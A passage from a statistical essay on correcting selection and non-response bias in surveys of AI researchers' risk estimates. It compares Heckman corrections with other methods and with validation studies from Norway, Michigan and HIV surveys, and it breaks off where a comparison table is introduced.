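**Heaping** on round answers such as 5%, 10% and 50% produces spikes at −2.94, −2.20 and 0 on the log-odds scale, which no smooth curve has. The two-step procedure works with averages, so rounding does little harm if it moves answers up as often as down. Otherwise it can do a lot of harm. In the lottery example, the two groups of specialists averaged 29% and 21%. If everyone in the first group believed 29% but reported 30%, and everyone in the second believed 21% but reported 20%, the corrected average would fall from 6.8% to about 4%.

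Some people answer 50% to say that they have no idea, not because they are rounding an estimate. Treating their answer as a precise estimate puts them well above most of their colleagues.

The number an analyst substitutes for an answer of 0% can change the corrected figure a lot. Suppose 5% of the specialists in the half with easier entry answered 0%, nobody in the other half did, and the analyst replaced each zero with 0.1% to get the averages above. Replacing the zeros with one in a million instead would lower the average of the half with easier entry by 0.35 units, and the corrected figure would fall from 6.8% to 1.6%. Zeros are probably rare among specialists. They matter more in surveys of AI researchers in general, where an analyst can avoid the problem by reporting a median.

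Opinion may divide into camps. Suppose one potential entrant in ten belongs to a worried camp whose estimates average 20%, while everyone else's average 1%. Only people in the worried camp enter, and within that camp entry is unrelated to belief. A lottery raises entry from 2% in one half of the pool to 8% in the other. Specialists would average 20% in both halves, so the correction would detect no selection and give an estimate of 20%. The pool's true average, taken in log-odds, is equivalent to 1.4%. The instrument is valid here, and the error comes entirely from assuming that beliefs follow a single bell curve.

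In Heckman's model, if ρ is positive, the chance of entering the field always rises with a person's estimate of the risk. But it may fall again at very high estimates, because someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain may see no point in working to prevent it. Nine of the 59 attendees in the Summit survey gave 70% or more, so high estimates do not keep everyone out. Without knowing how many people outside the field hold such views, an analyst can't tell whether they are more or less likely to enter than people who say 30%.

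These features are especially troublesome for maximum likelihood, which uses the shape of the distribution of answers as well as their average. If beliefs in the pool are normal and ρ is positive, specialists' answers in log-odds should have a longer upper tail than lower tail. The Summit's answers look skewed in this way, with 0.72 units between the lower quartile (14%) and the median (25%) and 1.10 between the median and the upper quartile (50%). Maximum likelihood could treat this skew as evidence of selection, but the skew could equally come from people choosing 50% because they don't know, or from a pool in which beliefs are naturally skewed.

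### What the alternatives still need

Statisticians have relaxed normality in several ways. The table shows whether each method recovers the intercept, and so the pool's average.

| Method | What it still needs | Recovers the intercept? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-t model | A symmetric, single-peaked distribution | Yes, if the distribution is right |
| Copula model | A correct choice of each distribution and of the link between them | Yes, if the choices are right |
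| Series estimator | An instrument | Only with people almost certain to enter |
| Bounds on slopes without an instrument | Straight-line effects of measured characteristics | No |
| Machine learning with an instrument | A strong instrument and a large sample | No, only differences between groups |

#### Other named distributions

The *selection-t model*, which Marchenko and Genton introduced in 2012, replaces the joint normal distribution with a joint t-distribution. It adds one parameter, the degrees of freedom, which controls how thick the tails are. In *Heckman selection-t model* (2020), Lachos Davila, Prates and Dey found in simulations that it was more robust than the normal version.

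The assumed distribution can change the conclusion as well as the estimate. Ding (2014), in *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models*, re-examined three real datasets from earlier studies and found signs of thick tails in each. Whether selection appeared to exist depended heavily on the assumed distribution. Thick tails may not be the only problem. *A Generalized Heckman Model With Varying Sample Selection Bias and Dispersion Parameters* (2020) suggests that the normal model's fragility may come from assuming the same ρ for everyone.

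The selection-t model's weakness for AI risk is that it uses one number to set how heavy the tails are for both the specialists' answers and the push. The analyst can observe the spread of the answers but not the push, so the estimate of the push's tails comes partly from the tails of the answers. The model also allows only one peak, so it would fail in the example with two camps.

A *copula* is a formula that joins two distributions chosen separately. An analyst could use one to combine a normally distributed push with skewed beliefs, or to assume that push and belief are closely linked only among very worried people. The model recovers the intercept because the chosen formulas specify what people outside the field believe. Specialists' answers can rule out some formulas, but many others will fit equally well and give different averages. Azzalini and colleagues add that copulas are less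 natural for discrete data, which would include heavily rounded answers.

Their own framework handles such answers more directly, by multiplying the share of the pool that holds each belief, *f*(*y*), by the chance that a person with that belief is observed, *G*(*y*). The analyst can choose any form for either, so *f* can have spikes at round numbers and *G* can fall at high estimates. But specialists' answers reveal only the product. If many specialists say 30%, that belief may be common in the pool, or it may be rare but very likely to lead people into the field. To estimate the pool's average, the analyst needs to restrict *f* and *G* or find outside information about one of them.

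#### Flexible curves and bounds

A *series estimator* drops the formula for λ. The analyst estimates each person's chance of entry and then adds that chance, its square and perhaps higher powers to the outcome equation, so that the data determine the shape of the correction. Das, Newey and Vella published the best-known version in 2003. A series estimator still needs an instrument, as Honoré and Hu (2020) note in *Selection Without Exclusion*.

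The flexible curve has its own constant, which an analyst cannot separate from the intercept using the data. The analyst could try to estimate the intercept by extending the curve to a 100% chance of entry, but the result would depend on which powers the curve includes. In the lottery example, a straight line through the specialists' averages at 2% and 8% entry reaches −7.43 at 100%, which is the same implausible 0.06% that the uniform distribution gave.

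Honoré and Hu ask what an analyst can learn without an instrument or a named distribution. The analyst compares two groups with different entry rates, drawing a curve of the specialists' answers for each, scaled so that the area under it equals the share of the group that entered. In Honoré and Hu's model, anyone who enters from the group with the lower rate would also have entered from the other group. So if the analyst shifts one curve by the true difference in belief between the groups, the lower-rate curve must fit under the other. The analyst can rule out any shift that makes the curves cross, and the remaining shifts bound the difference.

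These bounds can be narrow. Honoré and Hu used survey data on about 128,000 women in four south-western US states to compare the wages of third-generation Mexican Americans with those of non-Hispanic white Americans. Their estimated bounds put the difference between −0.086 and −0.080 in log wages, or about 8%. When they assumed normal errors, maximum likelihood gave −0.078, but Heckman's two-step procedure gave −0.013. Honoré and Hu conclude that the normality assumption is doubtful for women, whose wages were the original application of Heckman's model.

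The same method could bound the difference in belief between engineers and philosophers who work on AI risk, but not the overall level of their beliefs, because shifting everyone's beliefs by the same amount leaves the comparison of curves unchanged.

#### Machine learning

Recent methods use machine learning to account for many measured characteristics without assuming straight-line effects. Most of them estimate the effect of a treatment, such as job training, on an outcome that is missing for some people. Bia and colleagues show that the average for the whole population can be recovered if selection depends only on recorded characteristics. For AI risk, this would mean two people with the same CV are equally likely to enter the field whatever they believe. A Heckman correction would then be unnecessary.

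When unrecorded causes also matter, Bia and colleagues use an instrument to compare people with equal chances of selection. This gives the effect of the treatment among people who were selected. Extending it to everyone else requires also assuming that the effect doesn't depend on whether a person was selected. Even then, the method gives only a difference between treatments, because the selection bias cancels only when the analyst subtracts one average from the other. Their simulations used several thousand observations, far more than the 59 answers from the Summit.

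Lee and Liu use machine learning to calculate bounds without an instrument, but the bounds apply only to people whose outcomes would be observed under every treatment being compared. In a survey of specialists, those would be people who would have entered the field regardless, and they are the group least like the outsiders whose beliefs are missing.

Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, start from an estimate that assumes selection depends only on recorded characteristics, and then calculate how wrong it could be. The largest possible error is the product of a number calculated from the data and two strengths: how strongly unrecorded causes are linked to the outcome, and how strongly they are linked to selection. Researchers have to judge these two strengths, for example by comparing them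 with those of recorded characteristics. The method also estimates a difference, which in their application is the gender wage gap. For AI risk, the main unrecorded cause is what people believed before they entered the field, and recorded characteristics such as age or degree subject are a poor guide to how strongly those beliefs affect entry or later estimates.

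## Correcting for who answers the survey

An analyst can correct for field entry only if past events happen to provide a usable instrument. Survey response is easier to correct for, because surveyors can create an instrument by varying how hard they try to get each person to reply. If they offer $50 to a randomly chosen half of the people on their list, more of that half will reply, even though the two halves held the same opinions on average beforehand. Sending extra reminders to a random half works the same way.

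The calculation is the same as in the lottery example, except that replying to the survey replaces entering the field, and we estimate the average answer of everyone invited.

### A survey of professors that randomised its invitations

No survey of AI risk appears to have used such a design for a Heckman correction. The closest precedent is the National Survey of Academic Researchers, which covered professors at about 150 large American universities. Myers and Tham (2023) used it in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* to study how professors would respond to research grants of different sizes and lengths. Between October 2022 and March 2023, the survey team emailed 131,672 people, of whom 4,388 (3.3%) completed the questionnaire.

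In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) randomly assigned each person invited to their survey one of four incentives: nothing, a lottery for a gift card, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, or both the lottery and the vote. They also randomly assigned each person zero, one or two reminders. They then estimated how each incentive and reminder affected the completion rate.

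| Invitation | Effect on completion rate |
|---|---|
| No incentive and no reminder | 1.97% (starting point) |
| One of the two incentives | +0.30 percentage points |
| Both incentives | +0.80 |
| One reminder | +1.12 |
| Two reminders | +1.88 |

About 1.9% of people who received no incentives or reminders completed the survey, compared with about 4.5% of those who received all of the incentives and reminders. Reminders accounted for most of the increase and cost almost nothing to send.

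The design reduced the number of responses. If the team had sent everyone both incentives and two reminders, a completion rate of 4.5% would have produced about 5,900 responses instead of 4,388. Myers and Tham accepted the smaller sample because giving everyone the same incentives and reminders would have left them with no way to correct for non-response.

### What the correction changed

Myers and Tham estimated each person's chance of completing the survey from the incentives and reminders, together with academic rank, institution and field. They calculated λ from this chance and added it to their regressions.

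The correction made very little difference. In five regressions on how a hypothetical grant would change a professor's research strategy, the coefficient on λ was never significantly different from zero. Another set of regressions estimated how much grant money professors would give up for an extra year to spend it. The estimate is $57,375 in the main table and $57,353 in an appendix table that shows the coefficient on λ. The $22 difference may not be due to the correction, because according to the paper, every regression includes λ. In three of the four versions of this analysis, the coefficient on λ was significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

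Bertolotti and colleagues ran four more regressions on how much salary professors would trade for research money or for a change in administrative duties. The coefficient on λ was not significant in any of them either. Both papers take these results as evidence that the respondents were not unusual in the ways that mattered.

The evidence is good enough for Myers and Tham's questions, but it would not be good enough for a risk survey. They mainly wanted to know how answers change with the size and length of the grant, which they had assigned at random. Selection largely cancels out when they compare answers across grants, but it does not cancel out of an average, which is what a risk survey would report.

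To estimate the average for everyone invited, an analyst has to set λ to zero. Among Myers and Tham's respondents, λ had a mean of 2.40 and a standard deviation of only 0.10, so zero is 24 standard deviations below the mean. Even if the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in λ appears negligible, the correction is 24 times that effect.

For example, 36% of respondents said that a grant would lead them to work faster. The coefficient on λ was −0.008 per standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.007. Multiplying by 24 gives a correction of 19 percentage points, so the estimated share among everyone invited is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 88%. These figures are rough, since a straight line is a crude model for a yes-or-no answer. But they show that the coefficient on λ can be statistically insignificant even when we know almost nothing about the population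 average.

The result for the question about money is even stranger. Professors considered a shorter grant, worth $782,000 on average, and named the amount at which a longer one would be equally attractive. Their answers averaged $607,000. Setting λ to zero raises that figure to about $839,000, which would mean that the typical professor needs a larger grant to make up for having more time to spend it. This is probably sampling error, since the 95% interval runs from about $590,000 to $1.09 million.

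Suppose the same professors had been estimating AI risk, their answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 log-odds units, and the corrected average was 5%. If λ varied as little as it did in this survey, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 14%, even with more than 130,000 invitations.

The corrections in the 2025 paper are more precise because salary and the other variables in its model explain 82% to 96% of the variation in answers. An analyst of AI risk has no predictor that strong. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Grace and colleagues found that most of the demographic characteristics they checked were not significantly associated with how good or bad respondents expected advanced AI to be.

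### The payment experiment in the 2023 AI survey

The 2023 survey contained a small experiment that could have served as an instrument. Grace and colleagues randomly chose 5% of their 20,066 email addresses, about 1,003 people, to receive an offer of $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and another 5% to receive an invitation with no reward. They invited both groups on October 11, 2023.

The purpose was to find out whether payment would raise the response rate, and Grace and colleagues report that the paid group's rate was substantially higher. They then extended the $50 offer to everyone, including the people they had first invited without a reward, and on October 15 they invited the other 90% of the list.

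This was a sensible way to collect the most answers, but it spoiled the instrument. By the time the survey closed on October 24, both pilot groups had received an offer of $50 and up to five reminders, so their final response rates may have been close. If the rates were 16% and 14%, the correction would multiply one group's average by 23 and subtract 22 times the other's. With the same spread of answers as before and a corrected average of 5%, the 95% interval would run from less than 0.01% to 99%.

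An analyst could still use part of the experiment by counting as respondents only people who answered before the unpaid group heard about the money. Until then, the two groups differed only in the original offer. That period probably lasted just a few days, though, and many people answer surveys only after a reminder.

The people in the unpaid group who ignored the first invitation but answered after the later offer of payment include some whom payment brought in. Others would have answered late anyway, so an analyst would have to subtract the difference between early and late respondents in the group that was offered payment from the start.

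The correction requires knowing each respondent's pilot group and response date. The public data are anonymised, but anonymity alone is not an obstacle. Because Grace and colleagues assigned the payment at random, an analyst can calculate λ from the number of people invited and the number who replied in each group, without knowing anything about the nonrespondents. Outsiders can attempt the correction if the public file includes the group and the date. If it doesn't, AI Impacts could add those two columns or run the analysis itself, without publishing anyone's name.

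### How many people such an experiment needs

Even if the organisers had left the pilot alone, it would have been too small. Suppose that 8% of people reply without payment and 15% reply when offered $50. These rates are invented, as are the others in this calculation. λ is then 1.86 for the unpaid group and 1.55 for the paid group, and the formula becomes:

corrected average = 6.11 × (paid group's average) − 5.11 × (unpaid group's average)

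With 1,000 people invited to each group, 150 would reply in one and 80 in the other. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 log-odds units, the standard errors of the two averages are 0.12 and 0.17. Multiplying these by 6.11 and 5.11 and combining the results gives the corrected average a standard error of 1.14. If the corrected average is 5%, the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 33%.

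The interval is so wide because the expected difference between the paid and unpaid groups is tiny. For example, if *ρσ* were 0.3 and the true average of everyone invited were 5%, the paid group would average 7.7% and the unpaid group 8.4%. That difference is 0.09 log-odds units, less than half its standard error of 0.21.

A simpler use of the pilot would be to skip the model and check whether the paid and unpaid groups gave different answers. However, similar answers would be weak evidence that beliefs have little to do with who replies, because a pilot of this size would miss even a very large bias about half the time. The gap between the groups would have to be about 0.41 units to have a 50% chance of being statistically significant. That gap corresponds to a *ρσ* of 1.34, which is strong enough selection to turn a true average of 5% into about 30% among the people who replied to the paid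 invitation.

The table compares some other designs, using the same spread of answers and the same corrected average of 5%.

| Invited per group | Response rates | Weight on the average of the group with more replies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% and 15% | 6.1 | 0.6% to 33% |
| 1,000 | 8% and 25% | 3.2 | 2.0% to 12% |
| 1,000 | 8% and 40% | 2.1 | 3.2% to 7.8% |
| 10,000 | 8% and 15% | 6.1 | 2.5% to 10% |

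Raising one group's response rate to 40% would narrow the interval more than inviting ten times as many people. It would also make the result less dependent on the assumption of a normal distribution. Reaching that rate might take a much larger payment, a phone call or a shorter questionnaire. A surveyor with a fixed budget may do better to follow up persistently with 1,000 people than to email 20,000.

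The design with 10,000 people per group was feasible in 2023, because the organisers' list was almost exactly long enough for both groups. At these invented rates, paying only half of the list would have cut the payments from $150,000 to $75,000 and the number of answers from 3,000 to 2,300. The resulting interval, 2.5% to 10%, would still be wide. Its upper end is double the estimate, and the wording of the extinction question also made a twofold difference in the actual survey. But the design would give the first experimental estimate of non-response bias in a survey of this kind.

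These intervals account only for sampling error in people's answers. Including uncertainty about the response rates would widen them a little, and a departure from the assumed normal distribution could matter more.

### Whether payment changes the answers

Payment is a valid instrument only if it affects who answers and not what they say. A $50 payment is unlikely to change anyone's view of AI risk, but it may change how carefully they answer. Someone who wants the money may rush and type 5% or 50% without much thought, while someone who feels well paid may take more care.

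The model allows for the $50 payment attracting researchers who would have answered carelessly anyway, since that changes only who responds. The exclusion restriction fails if payment changes a researcher's answer, for example if being paid makes them less careful and they say 6% instead of 5%. The formula then multiplies the change in log-odds by 6.11. If payment raised everyone's answer by only 0.1 log-odds units, enough to turn 5% into 5.5%, the corrected average would rise from 5% to 8.8%.

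The $50 payment was generous, at more than $180 an hour for a survey that Grace and colleagues estimated took a median of 16 minutes. They also recorded that about 200 participants gave probabilities that fell over time, for example by saying that an AI milestone was more likely to happen within ten years than within twenty, which is impossible. An analyst could treat such answers as a sign of inattention and compare how common they were in the two pilot groups. If they were equally common, payment would be less likely to have affected how carefully people responded, but the test would be weak because the pilot had only a couple of hundred respondents.

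Myers and Tham had a better check, because some American universities publish staff salaries. The salaries professors reported in the survey had a correlation of about 0.75 with the published ones, and the two figures differed by less than 30% for roughly three quarters of the professors. Myers and Tham used this comparison to judge whether respondents in general were paying attention. Repeating it for each incentive would show whether professors offered a chance to win a gift card answered less carefully than the rest.

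Surveyors can also remove most of the problem by mentioning the $50 in only half of the invitations, then telling everyone on the survey's first page that they will receive $50 for completing it. Both groups then expect the same reward when they start answering, so mentioning it in the invitation can affect only whether they open the survey. This works only if people whose invitations left out the payment don't hear about it from colleagues first.

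Reminders avoid the question of pay, but they delay answers. The delay hardly matters in a survey that is open for two weeks. The survey of professors, however, ran for about six months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a delay over such a period could change what people say about AI.

The correction also assumes that an offer makes everybody more willing to respond by the same amount. A donation to charity may appeal most to altruistic people, and if they tend to worry more about AI, the offer will bring in worried researchers in particular. Grace and colleagues let participants choose between money and a donation, but in some countries only the donation was available. The effect of cash also varies, since $50 means more to a doctoral student than to an engineer at a large AI company. Including career stage and employer in the selection equation, and letting the effect of payment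 differ between them, would account for this variation but not for differences in altruism. Myers and Tham acknowledge that they could not rule out a similar problem in their own work, where people who respond to incentives may differ in some unmeasured way that also affects their answers.

### The organisers' case that the bias is small

Grace and colleagues tried to prevent bias and looked for signs of it, but did not attempt a Heckman correction. They reported no evidence that the bias was strong. Their case has four main parts, some much stronger than others.

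The invitation emails did not mention risk, so people's views on it gave them little reason to accept or refuse. This probably reduced the bias. But Grace and colleagues point out that the emails linked to earlier rounds of the survey and named some of the organisers and their institutions, including AI Impacts. The earlier rounds had attracted publicity, and many researchers had taken part in one. Anyone who recognised the survey knew that it would ask about extinction.

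Of the 2,778 people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. So hardly anyone quit when they reached the questions about catastrophe. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. If they are included, about 81% of the people who opened the survey finished it. More importantly, the completion rate covers only people who chose to take part, and about 15,700 others did not.

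The organisers drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked up their details in public sources. This comparison is the only part of the case that uses data about non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people working in industry were 61% as common, which implies that about 10% of people in industry replied, compared with 15% of everyone invited. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

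Some of these differences are large, even though the paper's abstract says that most groups responded at similar rates. But they probably had little effect on the average risk estimate. Suppose 30% of non-respondents worked in industry but only 18% of respondents did, and people in industry gave answers half a log-odds unit lower than everyone else. Replacing the respondents' average with the average of everyone invited would lower the estimate by only about 0.05 units, or from 5% to 4.8%.

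The comparison's weakness is that it uses only public information. Two professors with the same employer, citations and year of graduation can disagree completely about AI risk. If the worried one is more likely to reply, comparing CVs won't reveal it, because the comparison checks *z* but does not measure ρ.

Only 10.3% of participants had thought a great deal about the social impacts of advanced AI, and only 7.6% had thought a great deal about when it would arrive. Grace and colleagues conclude that people who treat the future of AI as an ideological cause cannot have made up a large part of the sample. The 5% median among participants who had thought less about the subject also suggests that the headline figure does not depend on a committed minority.

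That conclusion is reasonable, but a small share of enthusiasts among respondents does not mean that enthusiasm had little effect on who replied, because nobody knows how common enthusiasts were on the full list. If 10.3% holds for all 2,778 respondents, about 286 of them had thought a great deal about social impacts. Suppose only 2% of the people with working email addresses, or 369, fitted that description. Then 77% of those 369 would have replied, compared with 14% of everyone else.

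The median among less interested participants has a similar limitation. These people had thought little about the subject but were still willing to spend 15 minutes on the survey. Others who had thought just as little ignored the invitation, perhaps because they considered such questions silly. Their opinions could be quite different and cannot be inferred from the respondents' answers.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because of the survey's content. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. If he had been in the organisers' sample of non-respondents, the comparison would have recorded that he was a senior academic with many citations, but not his objection.

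One refusal doesn't show how many others there were. Researchers who find the subject frightening may also avoid the survey, and some worried people may be too busy working on the problem to fill in questionnaires, so the average could be too high or too low. The case for a small bias lacks a check that can detect either kind of absence. Three of its four parts concern the wording of an email or people who did respond.

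Organisers could test for such refusals by sending half of the list the vague invitation and the other half one that mentions the risk of human extinction. If both groups gave the same average answer, beliefs about risk would be unlikely to have much influence on who replies once people know the topic. Different averages would show that the vague wording matters and that anyone who recognises the survey despite it is a source of bias. The organisers could not use the result in an ordinary Heckman correction, because an explicit invitation may attract some people and put off others. Mentioning extinction might also change people's answers, so a difference between the groups might not be entirely due to selection.

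### What a perfect correction would leave in place

If a future survey randomised its payments among enough people, payment did not affect anyone's answers, and the assumption of a normal distribution was correct, the corrected figure would estimate the average opinion of everyone on the invitation list. Its meaning would still depend on how people got onto that list.

In the earlier lottery example, the 1,000 specialists averaged 23%, while the whole pool of potential entrants would have averaged 6.8% as specialists. If only the more worried half of the specialists answered a survey, the published average might be 30%. A perfect correction for non-response would bring it back to 23%. The gap between 23% and 6.8% comes from who chose to enter the field, and paying people to answer a survey can't affect a career choice they made five years earlier.

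An analyst who wants the pool's average from a survey of specialists therefore needs both corrections. In the simplest case the outcome equation has two extra terms:

average answer = *xβ* + *ρ*₁*σλ*₁ + *ρ*₂*σλ*₂

Here *λ*₁ and *ρ*₁ describe field entry, and *λ*₂ and *ρ*₂ describe survey response among specialists. Each filter needs its own instrument. The formula holds only if the unobserved factors that lead people to enter the field are unrelated to those that lead them to answer surveys about it. This is doubtful, since the most committed specialists may well be the most willing to talk about their work. If the two sets of factors are related, the formulas for both terms become more complicated and the analyst must also estimate their correlation.

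Correcting the survey of AI authors for non-response would be enough to show what people who currently publish at the main AI conferences think. It would not recover the opinions of people who left AI research, or never joined it, because they thought it too dangerous.

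## Testing corrections where the missing answers are known

Nobody can look up how AI researchers who ignored a survey would have answered it. In a few other fields, researchers have found the missing answers in government records or estimated them from a later group in which almost everyone answered. In these tests, Heckman corrections with respectable instruments did worse than no correction.

### A randomised incentive that made the estimate worse

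In April 2020, Norway's national statistics agency invited a random sample of adults to take a survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown. In *Selection in Surveys* (2021), Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues used this survey to test corrections for non-response. They randomly varied each person's chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 for completing the online survey. Of the people offered nothing, 45.7% took part, compared with 51.6% of those with a 7% or 10% chance of winning. Administrative records gave the true earnings and employment of everyone invited, including those who never replied.

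According to the records, 57% were employed before the lockdown. Among participants the figure was 65%, 8 points too high. The Heckman correction gave 83%, 26 points too high.

The instrument had no obvious flaw. The agency had assigned the incentives at random, and they don't seem to have changed what people said. Participants' answers about whether they had applied for unemployment benefits matched the records 98% of the time, with hardly any difference between incentive groups.

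Earnings show what went wrong. Before the lockdown, participants offered nothing had earned $3,666 a month on average, and those with the largest incentives about $4,026. At these participation rates λ is 0.87 and 0.77, so the formula from the lottery example becomes:

corrected average = 9.1 × (average with large incentives) − 8.1 × (average with none)

This comes to about $6,900, more than twice the true average of $3,096. Larger incentives had brought in people with higher earnings, so the formula implies that those who still didn't take part earned even more, but they averaged only about $2,100.

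Dutz and colleagues think some non-participants read the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time, while others never saw it. The first group tended to be well paid, and the second was less likely to have a job. A better incentive can persuade only the first group, but a reminder can reach some of the second. The people who answered only after the April 27 reminder had in fact earned less, at $3,244 a month.

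An analyst could have used that reminder as the instrument instead. Among people offered nothing, 38.4% answered before the reminder, and their earnings averaged $3,746. By the end, about 46% had answered, and the average had fallen to $3,666. With these figures, the same calculation gives an average of about $3,100.

| Average monthly earnings before the lockdown | |
|---|---|
| True value, from the records | $3,096 |
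| Participants offered no incentive, uncorrected | $3,666 |
| Heckman formula, using the incentive | about $6,900 |
| Heckman formula, using the reminder | about $3,100 |

The near-perfect match in the last row is partly luck, since sampling error alone could move that estimate by about $600 either way. The error in the incentive-based estimate could be more than $3,000. Still, correcting with the two instruments shifts the estimate in opposite directions, and an analyst without the records would not have known which result to believe.

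Dutz and colleagues then built a model that treats not seeing the invitation and declining it as separate causes of nonresponse. The model needs randomised incentives and repeated contact attempts, as *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) points out. It also needs a figure for how many people never saw the invitation, which the team set at 40% on the advice of the agency's survey staff. One version produced ranges that contained the truth for five of six outcomes, while comparable ranges from the one-cause model contained it for none. A stricter version put earnings before the lockdown between $4,171 and $4,376, which is much closer to the truth than $6,900 but not as close as the uncorrected average.

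The roughly 15,700 researchers who didn't reply to the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI probably split the same way. Many presumably never read the email, and others read it and refused, perhaps because of what they think about AI risk. A payment experiment would reveal something about those who refused but very little about those who never read the email. Using reminders as well would help, but only if opinions stay the same between contacts. Dutz and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for facts such as past earnings but less so for beliefs about the future.

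Their result also casts doubt on the reassuring findings from the survey of American professors. Myers and Tham put incentives and reminders into a single selection equation. If incentives brought in people who differed from other respondents in one direction, and reminders brought in people who differed in the opposite direction, the effects would partly cancel, and the coefficient on λ would look small even though selection was strong.

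### Better data against better methods

Until 2007, high school students in Michigan chose whether to take a college entrance exam such as the ACT, and about 64% did. The state then made the exam compulsory, and the rate rose to 98.5%. Garlick and Hyman (2021), in *Quasi-Experimental Evaluation of Alternative Sample Selection Corrections*, applied eight correction methods to scores from 2005, when a third of students were missing, and compared the results with the nearly complete scores from 2008. They reweighted the later students to match the earlier ones on measured characteristics, but the comparison still assumes that the two groups were alike in other ways.

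The two instruments were the driving distance from a student's home to the nearest test centre and severe weather near the centre in the day before an exam. Students with the easiest access were 10 to 13 percentage points more likely to take the exam than those with the hardest access. The instruments also passed a *placebo test*, which checks for a connection that should not exist. After controlling for the other characteristics, neither distance nor weather was significantly related to scores on a state test that all students take at school.

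The next table gives the average squared error in the estimated differences between groups of students, such as rich and poor.

| Measured characteristics in the model | No correction | Heckman with instruments | Heckman without instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student demographics | 0.38 | 2.26 | 7.54 |
| Plus school and district data | 0.34 | 0.45 | 2.22 |
| Plus the student's other test scores | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.75 |

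The uncorrected regression was the most accurate of the three in every row. With only demographics in the model, students who received free or cheap school lunches scored 2.87 points lower than other students in the complete data. The uncorrected estimate of this gap was 1.84 points, and the Heckman estimate with instruments was 0.12. Without instruments, the Heckman model estimated that these students scored 2.18 points *higher*.

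Garlick and Hyman suggest two reasons for the failure. The unexplained part of the scores was not normally distributed, and λ was almost a straight-line function of the other variables even with the instruments included. Four more flexible methods, which don't assume a normal distribution, mostly did better than the Heckman model but not consistently better than the uncorrected regression.

All these errors concern differences between groups and exclude the intercept, which is needed to correct AI risk estimates. The average score of students who chose to take the exam was 1.3 points too high. The flexible methods could not correct this because differences in distance and weather did not move any student's chance of taking the exam from near 0% to near 100%.

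An early version of the study, *Data vs. Methods* (Garlick 2016), did compare predicted scores. Every method predicted poorly from demographics and school data, but well once it included students' scores on other tests. Those scores explained 59% of the variation in exam results, while all the other characteristics combined explained 17%. Common background variables did not correct the error in Norway either. When Dutz and colleagues weighted the high-incentive participants by age, sex, schooling and immigration status, the overestimate of job losses grew from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

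For AI risk, the closest thing to an earlier test score is a person's estimate of the risk from before they chose a career. This estimate can be used as an ordinary covariate, though not as a shadow variable. Hardly anyone has collected such estimates, but the organisers of recurring surveys might be able to find some by checking which past respondents have since become specialists.

### Corrections that nobody could check

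Surveys of HIV prevalence often ask people to give blood. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* (McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues, 2015) cites long-term data indicating that people who know or suspect they are infected are less likely to agree. The usual instrument for correcting this bias is the interviewer, because some interviewers are more persuasive than others but none can affect the result of a blood test.

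In 2011 Till Bärnighausen and colleagues applied a Heckman-type model with this instrument to a 2007 survey in Zambia, and it greatly changed the estimate of HIV prevalence among men. To check that result, Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, used six national surveys and a study from rural South Africa, and compared the original approach with a second way of modelling selection. Nobody had tested the people who refused, so a replication of this kind can show that a correction is reproducible and doesn't depend on one analyst's choices, but not how many of the refusers had HIV.

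How much this matters depends on how many people refused. In *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, Palma, Marra and colleagues (2022) studied surveys in seven African countries where 84% of people gave blood. The largest difference between their estimates and those of conventional methods was about 5%, in Lesotho. *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* reports that only 35% of women and 27% of men gave blood in a survey in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. λ is 0.29 when 84% give blood and over 1 at both KwaZulu-Natal rates, so the KwaZulu-Natal correction relies much more on the assumed relationship between HIV status and refusal.

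The interviewer is a valid instrument only if persuasive interviewers meet the same mix of people as other interviewers do. The instrument would fail if supervisors sent their most persuasive interviewers to districts where HIV, and therefore refusal, was more common. A telephone survey of AI researchers would have a further problem, because an interviewer who is good at persuading people to take part might also influence their opinions, whereas no interviewer can influence the result of a blood test.

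Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, corrected an opinion survey, the 2024 American National Election Study, without an instrument. About 65% of the people contacted for the survey did not respond. Participants had rated how much they liked the interview, and the method treats those who disliked it as the ones who came closest to not responding. If those participants answered differently from the others, the model extends that difference to the nonrespondents.

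The correction hardly changed the estimate of views on the death penalty, for which the estimated ρ was 0.03. For life satisfaction, ρ was 0.47, and the estimated share of people who were only slightly satisfied or not satisfied at all rose from 11% to 31%. Nobody knows whether 31% is closer to the truth than 11%. People who are unhappy with their lives may dislike interviews but still answer surveys as readily as everyone else, in which case the model would estimate selection that didn't exist.

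As a check, Lafférs and colleagues added an instrument for the 1,946 people who had answered online. The instrument was how easy they said it was to get internet access for the survey. It predicted how much people liked the interview but had no significant relationship with any of the eight opinions in the study. Adding it changed ρ by at most 0.05. They conclude that the original estimates were not spurious.

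That conclusion is too strong. The study recorded ease of access only for people who took part, so the check shows that the instrument predicts liking the interview but doesn't show that it predicts responding. Both versions of the model also assume joint normality and interpret the interview rating the same way, so a mistake in the assumption or the interpretation would affect both versions. Lafférs and colleagues are more cautious about life satisfaction, and present the result as an illustration of how sensitive the survey is to non-response.

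### How an AI risk survey compares

The next table compares the two studies that had a known answer with the two corrections an analyst of AI risk might attempt. The 2% rate of entry into the field is the invented figure used earlier.

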